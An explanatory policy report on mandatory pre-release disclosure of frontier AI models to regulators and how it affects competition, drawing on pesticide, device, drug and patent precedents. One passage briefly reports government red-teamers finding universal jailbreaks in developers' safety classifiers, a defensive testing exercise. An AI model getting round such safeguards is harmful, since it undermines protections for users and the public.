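# Mandatory pre-release disclosure of AI models to regulators and its effects on competition

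## What developers disclose before release, and how this can affect competition

Mandatory pre-release disclosure requires AI developers to give a public authority information about a model, or access to it, before the public can use it. China, the European Union, California and New York each have some version of this requirement in law. The US federal government had a reporting requirement between 2023 and 2025, and now runs an early-access programme that is formally voluntary.

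Governments usually justify mandatory pre-release disclosure on safety grounds, but it also affects competition between developers. Complying costs money and takes time, it gives people outside the company access to commercial secrets, and the rules can determine which customers get a product first. Some of these effects favour established firms over new entrants, though others may favour new entrants.

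Whether a disclosure measure is binding makes a large difference, but a measure labelled voluntary may not be voluntary in practice. A developer may be legally free to refuse an official's request and still think refusing unwise, because the same government can delay the product in other ways.

### From training to general release

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the best of the foundation models, which take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can serve many applications. "Best" is hard to apply in law, so legislators use a measurable threshold instead. In California, a model counts as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Wharton's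 *Developments in Accountable AI*. New York uses the same figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The federal programme uses a different threshold. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one that exceeds a threshold on a classified test of cyber capabilities. Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether the order applies, whereas it can work out for itself whether California's law does.

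After a developer trains a model, the developer's own staff use it, often for months, for tasks such as writing code or running experiments. The developer may then give a few chosen customers a limited preview. General release comes last, when anyone can pay to use the model or, if its weights are open, download and run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment.

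Developers can use a model internally before they release it, and a disclosure duty that begins at release doesn't cover that internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. Internal versions can also be less restricted than the product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change code or launch training runs.

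### Four duties

Laws and agreements ask for quite different things under the name of disclosure. In rising order of what the authority can do:

- Notification. The developer tells the authority that a model exists or is coming, and needs no permission to go ahead.
- Handing over documents or test results. Under California's binding law, large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The authority reads what the developer wrote and doesn't touch the model.
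- Pre-release access. The authority's own staff use and test the model. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, as Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported. The agreements are voluntary.
- Approval, which lawyers also call licensing or preclearance. The developer may not release the model until the authority agrees. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, gives China as its example, where the government holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

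In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) divide AI regulation into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warn that licensing is hard to distinguish from registration and auditing. A licence often requires registration, and an official who inspects tests before approving a product does much the same work as an auditor.

People disagree over whether developers are giving officials access to their models or seeking approval to release them. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework built on it is voluntary "in name only". A useful test is whether a developer can release a model without fear of the consequences when officials dislike what they find or haven't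 finished looking. If it can't, it is seeking approval, whatever the arrangement is called.

### The safety case

One reason to require disclosure is that developers know far more about their models than the authority does. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so officials learn something even if the firm doesn't cooperate. Kwon and Casper point out that officials get no such information about a model used only internally, and that they can't tell what to investigate without information that only an investigation would provide. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing starts.

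The other argument for disclosure before release is that some mistakes can't be undone. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "potentially irreversible harms" from powerful AI without proper safeguards, while noting that experts disagree about how likely they are. Open weights are the clearest example, since a developer can't recall files that others have copied. A July 2026 joint letter from companies that campaign for open weights, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposes early restrictions but acknowledges that developers lose control of the weights after release, according to AskFuzz's *Microsoft Nvidia urge US support for open AI models*.

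There is some evidence that government testing before release finds flaws. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The government testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. This account relies on what the companies chose to publish. It is also evidence specifically for giving testers access, since reading a notification would not have revealed these flaws.

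Guha and colleagues doubted in 2024 that language models added much to the danger of biological weapons beyond what Wikipedia offers, and thought that controls on laboratories might do more good. Models have improved a lot in the two years since. Their other objection has held up better. Small models keep catching up with larger ones, so a rule based on the number of computing operations may miss the models that matter.

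### How disclosure can tilt a market

Compliance costs a small developer roughly as much as a large one, because both need about the same staff to run the tests, write the reports and answer officials' questions. If this work cost every developer $10 million a year (an assumed figure), a firm with annual revenue of $68 billion would spend about 0.015% of it on compliance, while a firm with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%.

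Lawmakers can change this result with a size threshold. California and New York both use annual revenue of $500 million to define a "large" frontier developer. If firms below that line paid nothing at all, the illustration would come out like this:

| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as share of revenue, firms under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
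| $499 million | 2.0% | 0 |
| $501 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The exemption spares small firms, so the heaviest burden relative to revenue falls on firms just above the threshold. The size of that burden depends on where the threshold is set. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that the bill's authors raised it from $100 million to $500 million to meet opposition. At the lower figure, the worst-placed firm in this example would have paid 10% of its revenue. Any threshold also creates a jump in costs. The firm in the third row earns $2 million more than the one in the second and owes $10 million as a result. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports the concern that such a "regulatory cliff" will tempt companies to stay just below the threshold.

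The 20% figure probably overstates the problem for frontier models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model at California's threshold at about $100 million. A firm that can raise that much for one training run can find $10 million for paperwork, even if its sales are tiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues more generally that compliance would be a small fraction of development cost. Figures for frontier models would help, but the available estimates cover AI systems in general. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects such estimates for the EU's AI Act, which run up to €400,000 or a 17% overhead.

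Delay is a separate burden, and possibly a bigger one. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May 2026 draft of the federal order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, the signed version allows up to 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14. This disagreement suggests that a few weeks matter to companies. The 30 days also come before the model goes to other trusted partners, which are outside organisations that the government helps choose and that get the model before general release, so ordinary customers may wait longer. In the meantime, an incumbent can keep earning from its older models and use the new one internally, while a start-up with a single product has no income until the wait ends. But if only the most capable models have to wait, the delay falls on the leader and gives everyone else time to catch up.

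Developers also worry about leaks. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and a filing can contain several. Charnock and colleagues say that details of a model's family could alert a competitor to a new training run long before release, figures on computing power could expose research strategy, and a description of how staff use a model could reveal a workflow worth copying. They think developers and regulators can manage most of these risks by publishing only summaries, withholding some details for a short time and sending the sensitive parts to regulators in confidence. That seems right for published reports, but the approach also depends on the regulator keeping what it receives secure, and the paper argues for these protections without testing them. The federal order calls for confidentiality, insider-risk and intellectual-property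 protections.

Giving selected customers early access shifts the effect on competition to the markets where those customers compete. Under the federal order, developers work with the government to choose trusted partners, with the stated aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Early access makes sense as a way to let a bank or a power company patch its systems before attackers get the same tool. But a bank that has the best model a month before its competitors has an advantage over them, whatever the model's intended use. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, the first such request to an American company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that decisions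 about who may use such models are increasingly being made outside open political debate.

Officials' discretion over who may sell, and when, can also affect competition. The James Madison Institute argues that if the government controls a developer's access to revenue, an administration can extract concessions unrelated to safety. This discretion also makes it hard for developers to plan. Axios' *AI+ Government* described federal policy in June 2026 as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. After the government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 model that month, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concluded that developers can lose a flagship product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen.

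Unpublished review criteria favour firms that can ask officials about them. The administration finished its review framework by 1 August 2026 and previewed it to a selected group of technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers, according to Semafor. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) treats this as a competitive problem in its own right. Twenty-eight organisations, including Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, which rarely sign the same letter, also warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies may entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The letter names no developer that has lost business this way, so for now the mechanism is plausible, but the selective preview is only suggestive evidence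 for it. Guha and colleagues give firmer support for the general concern, using medicines and medical devices to argue that approval requirements raise barriers to entry and invite capture by the industry.

All of these effects can arise even when every company obeys the law. US competition law bars rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and bars a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly shutting others out. The Federal Trade Commission Act more broadly bans "unfair methods of competition", and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses this ban in relation to frontier developers.

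### Where disclosure can help competition

Buyers who can't judge a model's safety tend to choose a well-known developer, and disclosure gives them other evidence to consider. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers who disclose their practices earn more trust than those who don't, partly because others can check later claims against the disclosure. An unknown firm should gain more from this than a well-known one that buyers already trust, though the paper doesn't measure the effect.

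Comparable test results would help in a similar way, provided customers can see them. Developers choose which of their own scores to advertise, whereas a public body can put every model through the same test. Bommasani and colleagues list competition among the things that greater transparency can advance. Under the federal order, however, the benchmarking is classified, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they are of little use to a hospital choosing between two suppliers.

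Clear public rules also reduce the value of government connections. A start-up that can read the criteria, the deadlines and the list of required documents doesn't need a Washington office to find out what officials want. A government can publish the full procedure and still keep each company's filing confidential, because the rules contain no developer's secrets. In its letter, the coalition asks for something close to this. It accepts that some portions of the framework may have to stay secret, but insists that the framework's standards, requirements and structure should be public.

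## What older rules did in pesticides, wireless devices, medicine and patents

Few studies have directly measured how disclosure to a regulator affects competition between AI developers, because the rules are so new. Other industries have had comparable duties for decades. Pesticide makers submit safety studies, phone makers submit photographs of phones they haven't announced, and makers of heart implants wait months for permission to sell. Medicine has statistical studies covering hundreds or thousands of products, but the evidence on pesticides and wireless devices is mainly rules and a court case. These show how a government can divide up the value of a secret, but not how that affected prices or the number of competitors.

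### Who may use a pesticide maker's data

A company can't sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. The governing statute, FIFRA, requires the applicant to support its application with scientific data. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) explains that an applicant can submit its own studies or cite studies already in the agency's files, including ones that a competitor paid for. So a company that wants to sell a copy of an old weedkiller doesn't have to repeat the research or even see it, because EPA's staff consult the earlier file when they judge the new application.

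What the newcomer owes depends on the age of the data:

| Age of the data | Can a competitor's application rely on it? | What the competitor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years after EPA first registers the new active ingredient | Only if the owner agrees | Get written permission |
| After that, until 15 years after the owner submitted the study | Yes | Offer to pay |
| Older | Yes | File a form |

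The two periods start at different times. If a company submits a study two years before EPA registers the product, its exclusive period ends 12 years after submission, and competitors then have to pay for only three more years. The company can also earn up to three extra years of exclusivity, one for every three "minor uses" it adds to the registration. In this example, the full extension would eliminate the paying period.

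A competitor that relies on another company's data during the period when it must pay for them has to tell the data's owner that it plans to apply, and give the proposed product's name and active ingredients. The incumbent therefore learns about a rival product before it goes on sale, and could use the warning to cut prices or commit distributors to its own product.

The two companies negotiate the price. If they haven't agreed 90 days after the offer arrives, either can demand binding arbitration, and no court can review the award except for fraud or similar misconduct. EPA takes no part in either step. It can consider the data as soon as the newcomer makes the offer, so a dispute over the price doesn't by itself delay the application. If the newcomer later refuses to arbitrate or to pay the award, the owner can ask EPA to cancel the newcomer's registration.

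Nobody settled in advance how an arbitrator should set the price. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a law-journal article, describes an industry divided over whether payment should be based on what the studies cost or what they are worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that the studies cost $20 million and that citing them lets a newcomer start selling three years earlier and earn an extra $60 million in profit. If the companies split the cost equally, the newcomer pays $10 million. A payment based on value could be several times that, and a high enough one would leave the newcomer no better off than if it had repeated the studies.

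Monsanto, one of the few companies that invented new pesticides, thought the arrangement amounted to confiscation. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the data it gave EPA, and a trial judge agreed that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". The case reached the Supreme Court, which set that judgment aside in 1984. The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) held that trade secrets can be property, and that the US Constitution therefore requires the government to pay if it takes them. Whether EPA had taken anything depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

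- Before 22 October 1972 the statute was silent about what EPA could do with safety data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, so EPA could use or publish the data without taking any property.
- From that date until 30 September 1978 the statute let companies mark material as a trade secret, and barred EPA from publishing it or using it for a competitor without consent. If EPA now did either, it would be taking property, unless arbitration made up the loss.
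- From 1 October 1978 the statute contained the 10-year and 15-year rules. Monsanto knew the terms and submitted data anyway, so it couldn't complain when EPA followed them.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period, before 1972. A criminal law already barred officials from leaking trade secrets then, and she thought it gave companies at least as good a reason to expect secrecy as the later statute did. The majority replied that the criminal law punishes unauthorised leaks and doesn't guarantee that the government will never authorise a disclosure. Similarly, a general law against leaks may not protect AI developers if an American agency later decides to share the documents they submitted, so they need an explicit promise of secrecy when they submit them.

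O'Connor also distinguished between EPA using a trade secret internally and publishing it. If EPA only consults Monsanto's studies when it reviews an American competitor's product, Monsanto loses ground in the United States but keeps its position abroad. If EPA published the studies, Monsanto would lose its position abroad too. The 1978 law opened most health and safety data to the public, but EPA can't give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Manufacturing processes generally stay secret. This compromise is reasonable for a product whose safety people can judge without knowing how to make it.

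Congress believed that having to repeat research was a significant barrier to entry, and the Court accepted that removing this barrier to help competition was a legitimate purpose. It didn't test whether Congress was right. The justices noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research after 1978, which is some evidence that compulsory sharing hadn't discouraged the company from inventing. But this is one company over a few years, and the same law had just given it a decade of exclusivity for new ingredients.

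### Notice before manufacture, and secrecy with an end date

The rules for industrial chemicals show how a notification can turn into an approval. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to send EPA a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could generally start production if EPA had not acted by the end of the review period, which was 90 days, or up to 180 if EPA had good cause to extend it. Congress then changed the law so that EPA must reach a decision about the chemical's risks before the company can start. The wait now lasts as long as the review, so an understaffed agency can delay a product without ever objecting to it.

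A company can ask EPA to keep a chemical's identity confidential, and the public list then shows only a generic name. Since 2016, most of these claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

Phones, routers and most other radio transmitters need certification under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules before they go on sale, and the application includes photographs, a user manual, test reports and circuit diagrams. The FCC normally makes the file public once the certification takes effect, which could reveal a new phone to competitors weeks early. A manufacturer can therefore ask the FCC to delay the effective date. It can also ask the FCC to keep the photographs and manual confidential for up to 180 days or until the device goes on sale, whichever comes first. Circuit diagrams and descriptions of how the device works can stay confidential for the long term.

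The FCC's approach accounts for how quickly these secrets lose their value. The look of a new phone is worth hiding only until launch, after which anyone can buy one and take it apart, but a circuit design may be useful to a competitor for years. Frontier AI developers also have both kinds of secret. A model's existence and launch date stop being sensitive once it is on sale, but the training method may stay valuable through several later models.

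### The wait for the first product of a kind

Confidentiality doesn't help with delay, and the evidence on delay is much better. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in regulatory approval than the devices that followed it. An earlier version of the study, in Stern's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014), describes the data and method at length.

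Stern used records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose approval these devices require. The records cover applications that companies filed between 1977 and 2007 for 847 high-risk devices in 249 narrow product categories, such as drug-coated stents (tubes that hold an artery open). Stern estimated how a device's approval time varied with its place in the queue for its category. The estimates control for the company, the type of product, the trend over time, the company's experience with the FDA and whether the device qualified for priority review.

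Stern ran the same analysis on 693 new drugs and found the opposite. Each later place in the queue was associated with a review about 2% longer, so the first drug for a disease had a small advantage. Regulation doesn't always delay pioneers, so anyone applying the earlier finding elsewhere would need to know why drugs differ.

Stern found that approval took longer for the first device in a new product category. Once the analysis accounted for this, whether officials also had to understand a new technology did not help explain the delay. One example is the implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved its first one in 1984, and from 1997 it put some redesigned versions into new product categories. The first device in each of these categories was still slow to be approved, although the FDA had known the basic technology for years.

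Uncertainty about what the application should contain seems to matter more. Drug applications follow a standard format, usually with three phases of clinical trials. Devices vary too much for that, and companies often don't know what evidence officials will accept. The thesis repeats another researcher's account of Acorn Cardiovascular, a company that thought in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device to shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

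Stern also looked at nine types of device for which the FDA eventually published its evaluation criteria. For drug-coated stents, it did so in 2008, after five applications and four approvals. Across the nine types, reviews of later devices were on average about 40%, or 6.1 months, shorter. Some of that reduction may have come from practice, since FDA reviewers had already worked through several products of the same type by the time the criteria were written down. Even so, this is the best evidence available that published criteria save companies time.

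Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs the pioneer more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage*, a news report on a working version of the research, puts this at $6.7 million on top of an average $94 million. The thesis also estimates that the pioneer loses about 8% of the revenue it could expect over the product's life, because a device earns most of its money in its first years on the market.

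Small companies are less likely to develop entirely new devices. According to Fierce Biotech, companies that weren't publicly traded and had revenues under $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of entirely new ones. For heart and circulatory devices, the thesis finds that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. This fits the idea that delay hurts most when a company can't easily borrow, but doesn't prove it, since small companies might lack the money to develop entirely new devices even if the FDA approved them immediately.

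The study has other limits. It includes only devices that the FDA approved, so it misses those that companies abandoned because they expected a long wait. The measured time runs from application to decision, which includes time companies spent answering questions. High-risk devices are only about 1% of the devices the FDA regulates.

A separate chapter of the Stern thesis offers tentative evidence that companies understand the value of following a pioneer. It covers more than 1,500 members of the expert committees that advise the FDA, at 110 meetings. Members with a financial conflict of interest were 18% more likely to vote in favour of a new device, but no more likely to favour a new drug. Votes for products that competed with those of the companies the members had ties to drove the pattern. Voting for a competitor's product makes sense if its approval sets a precedent that the company's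 own product can use later. Experts with industry ties might also like the technology more.

Studies of medical devices have found benefits from both lighter and stricter review. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, used FDA records, patents and insurance claims to study what happened when the FDA regulated some devices more lightly. More companies entered, innovation rose, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe adverse events didn't increase. Rogers' explanation is that technical standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review before sale. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compared the American rules with the less demanding European ones and found signs that the extra US testing produced valuable information about the products. In its economic model, US policy was close to optimal and Europe would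 have gained from more testing. The two results are compatible, since loosening the rules for selected types of device can work even if the overall level of testing is about right.

Europe has since tightened its device rules, and manufacturers complain that the resulting delays discourage innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the research, says that until recently the evidence for this was largely manufacturers' own accounts. It reports a 2026 economic model of how delays reduce patent protection. A patent's term runs from the filing date, so every extra month of assessment shortens the time the company can sell with protection. By the model's estimate, three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. The mechanism is sound, but the size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions.

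Medical software is the closest of these products to AI. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* examines this software using Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear application requirements, and finds that a lack of knowledge can keep companies, particularly start-ups, out of the market. That fits the concern about small AI developers, though the study gives no figure for how many companies stayed out.

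### What competitors learn

When a company has to publish what it is doing, its competitors can copy it or avoid repeating its mistakes. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how drug companies respond when a competitor's drug fails. American drug developers have to register their clinical trials publicly and usually announce when they give up on a drug, so the industry can follow each project closely.

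When a competitor's drug project fails, a company faces less competition, but the failure may also suggest that its own drug is less likely to work. In a made-up example, a project has a 30% chance of a $1 billion payoff, so it is worth $300 million before costs. A competitor working on the same disease then drops out, which raises the possible payoff to $1.5 billion. If the competitor was using a different biological approach, the chance of success is unchanged and the project is now worth $450 million. If it was using the same approach, its failure might cut the chance of success to 15%, and the project would then be worth $225 million, less than before.

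Krieger's data cover 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger compares projects with news of a competitor's failure in the past two quarters to projects of the same age in the same disease area without such news.

Another company's failure in the same disease with a different approach had no measurable effect, on average, on whether companies stopped their own projects. Companies were about 17% more likely to stop a project after a failure with the same approach in a different disease, and 109% more likely when the failed drug shared both the disease and the approach. Companies stop about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so most projects continue even when that rate doubles. Krieger estimates that without learning from these failures, companies would have run 3.7% more phase II trial time,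 and that they redirected more than $2 billion as a result.

In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a skin cancer trial of its own drug, which targeted the same enzyme, citing that failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of a similar drug that it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

The main doubt about the study is whether companies were reacting to each other. Two drugs that work the same way may fail at around the same time for the same reason, even if neither company learns from the other. Krieger checked for this in several ways and found that companies weren't stopping projects at an unusual rate before the competitor's announcement. Companies also didn't respond to phase II failures elsewhere when their own projects had already reached phase III, where they know much more about their own drug. These results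 make learning the more likely explanation.

Stopping can also be the wrong decision. Krieger cites research at AstraZeneca which found that about half of safety failures in clinical trials came from side effects unrelated to the drug's main target. A competitor that quits after one of those failures may be abandoning a drug that doesn't cause the same side effects.

Competitors can also learn from successful drugs. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to chemically similar later ones and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successes. A company that tries something new pays for knowledge that others then use. Stern's device makers are in a similar position when they work out with the FDA what an application should contain.

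Patents give a cleaner test, because a law changed how soon competitors could read them. The United States used to keep a patent application secret until it granted the patent. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 made most applications public 18 months after filing, about two years earlier than before. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the change didn't affect. After the change, later patents cited the American patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies were duplicating less of each other's work. Firms whose wait for this information had been one standard deviation longer raised their research spending by 4%. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, since lawyers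 and examiners add many of them, but the rise in research spending also suggests that firms learned from the earlier disclosure.

Compulsory financial reporting, by contrast, reduced innovative activity, according to *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019). The study examined European rules that require firms above a certain size to publish more detailed accounts, and a German reform that made firms comply with such rules. Competitors, suppliers and customers learned from the accounts, but not enough to offset the loss across an industry, and innovation became more concentrated in a few large firms. The study covers financial statements, which reveal how profitable a business is without explaining its technology, so it doesn't show what publishing technical details would do.

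These two findings are compatible, because disclosure seems to do less damage to innovation when the company that discloses keeps some right over what it reveals. An inventor whose application becomes public early can still get a patent and then stop competitors from copying the invention. A small firm that publishes its accounts shows competitors where the profits are and gets no protection in return. Pesticide law makes companies submit data but gives them ten years of exclusive use.

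### What carries over to AI models

The clearest lesson for AI is that publishing regulators' criteria would shorten the wait for every developer, not just for firms that get a private preview, as some did with the US framework in 2026. AI models today look more like medical devices than drugs, because they differ from one another and there is no standard application that every developer knows how to fill in. If Stern is right about the cause of the delay, the first developer to submit a new kind of model will spend months finding out what officials want, and later developers will benefit.

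Frontier models are expensive, so the pioneers will probably be mostly large companies, and a rule that slows pioneers could help smaller followers. For devices, the share of small firms was twice as large among followers as among pioneers. But such a rule could also discourage small developers from trying new approaches.

Pesticide-style data sharing mostly doesn't carry over to AI. EPA can rely on Monsanto's studies when it reviews a copy because both products contain the same active ingredient. Two AI models from different developers are never the same in that way, so tests showing that one refuses to help with a cyberattack are weak evidence that the other will. Companies that build products on somebody else's model are an exception. They resemble pesticide formulators, which buy an active ingredient and mix it into a finished product. A start-up that adapts a tested model could reasonably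 cite and pay for the original developer's results, and would then need to test only what it had changed.

The time limits would also need to be much shorter for AI models. The trial court in the Monsanto case found that developing a pesticide can take 14 to 22 years, so ten years of exclusivity is reasonable. A frontier model may be out of date within a year of its release. Even the FCC's 180 days could cover most of the period in which a model's details matter to competitors.

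Delay needs the same adjustment. Stern's thesis estimates that the 7.2 months are 16% to 21% of the time a pioneering device can expect to have the market to itself, so that time is roughly three to four years. If we assume a frontier model leads its market for six months, a 30-day review takes up about 17% of that lead. A month's wait for an AI model may therefore be about as serious, in proportion, as seven months for a heart implant. The wait is less serious in one respect, because an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own code and research, whereas a device maker can't earn anything from a device in the United States while the FDA reviews it.

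Frequent updates to AI models cause a problem that the older systems largely avoid. EPA has a long list of pesticide changes that usually need no new data, including a different package size, a new brand name and even an adjustment to the percentage of active ingredient. Officials can write such a list because they know which changes are harmless. An AI developer may update a model many times after release, and a small amount of extra training can weaken the model's refusals or give it new skills. Requiring a new review for every update would cause repeated delays, but requiring none could soon leave people using a model very different from the approved one.

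A model's behavior is also hard to certify. A drug trial measures whether patients given a fixed dose do better than patients without it, and the result stays useful for years. A test of an AI model covers only the requests the testers thought of, and someone may find a way around the model's safeguards the day after release. This weakens the case for published criteria a little, because officials can't publish a standard they haven't worked out, and developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen in advance. Officials could avoid most of these problems by publishing the procedure and the kinds of risk under review while keeping the exact test questions secret.

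For medical devices, lighter review before sale seems to have worked partly because other checks remained. A manufacturer can recall a faulty implant or stop selling it, and patients can sue. An AI company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded, so Rogers' findings are a poor guide to open models.

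## The US reporting requirement of 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, created the first federal disclosure duty for American AI developers. In 2024 the duty legally required the largest developers to tell the Commerce Department about their models. It didn't let the department stop or delay a release, whereas companies that make pesticides or heart implants can't sell them until an official agrees. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

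### Who had to report, and what

The order covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

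Nobody can be sure what a planned model will be able to do, so the order also set a measurable threshold, which applied until the Commerce Department defined its own. A developer had to report a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure that California and New York later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

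Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, including each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. At an assumed 40% of its maximum, it would need about a month. The government would therefore learn which companies could train a frontier model quickly, as well as which ones planned to.

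Developers had to report their training plans and how they protected training from interference. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government published testing guidance, these reports had to include any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

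Because the requirement covered the results of "any" tests, a developer that ran few tests had little to report. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the tests had no common standard when reporting began. A careful developer could easily have looked more dangerous in its reports than a careless one.

### Why a defence law

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the administration needed an existing power. It chose the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president influence private industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The government had mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to the military, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van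 Arsdale and colleagues, 2024). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these surveys, and its last one on AI was in 1994.

This choice meant Commerce had to justify its questions on defence grounds. In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that military suppliers will need to build frontier models into their products, so the government must know which models exist, how reliable they are and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. The White House described a broader purpose. Its AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar", although the order contained no such bar. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo didn't say what the government might do with the answers when she described the coming survey in January 2024, according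 to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government*.

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether the Act allowed the reporting requirement. They argued that Congress wrote the Act to promote production rather than restrict it, and that AI wasn't a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues find both arguments weak, because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product and Section 705 doesn't require an emergency. The objection about restricting production would also be stronger against a licensing rule, since a company that has filed its report can carry on as before.

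Bullock and colleagues take more seriously the objection that this duty was "ongoing", in peacetime, with no end date, whereas earlier surveys collected information about an industry at one point in time. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush criticised even ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705 as an intrusion into Americans' businesses. Nobody had sued by July 2024, so the courts hadn't considered any of these arguments.

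### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a single mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September, it proposed turning this into a permanent system of quarterly reports.

A company would have to email BIS if it planned to carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquire a large cluster within the next six months. The deadlines would be the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send detailed questions, which would have to cover the subjects in the order but could go beyond them. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

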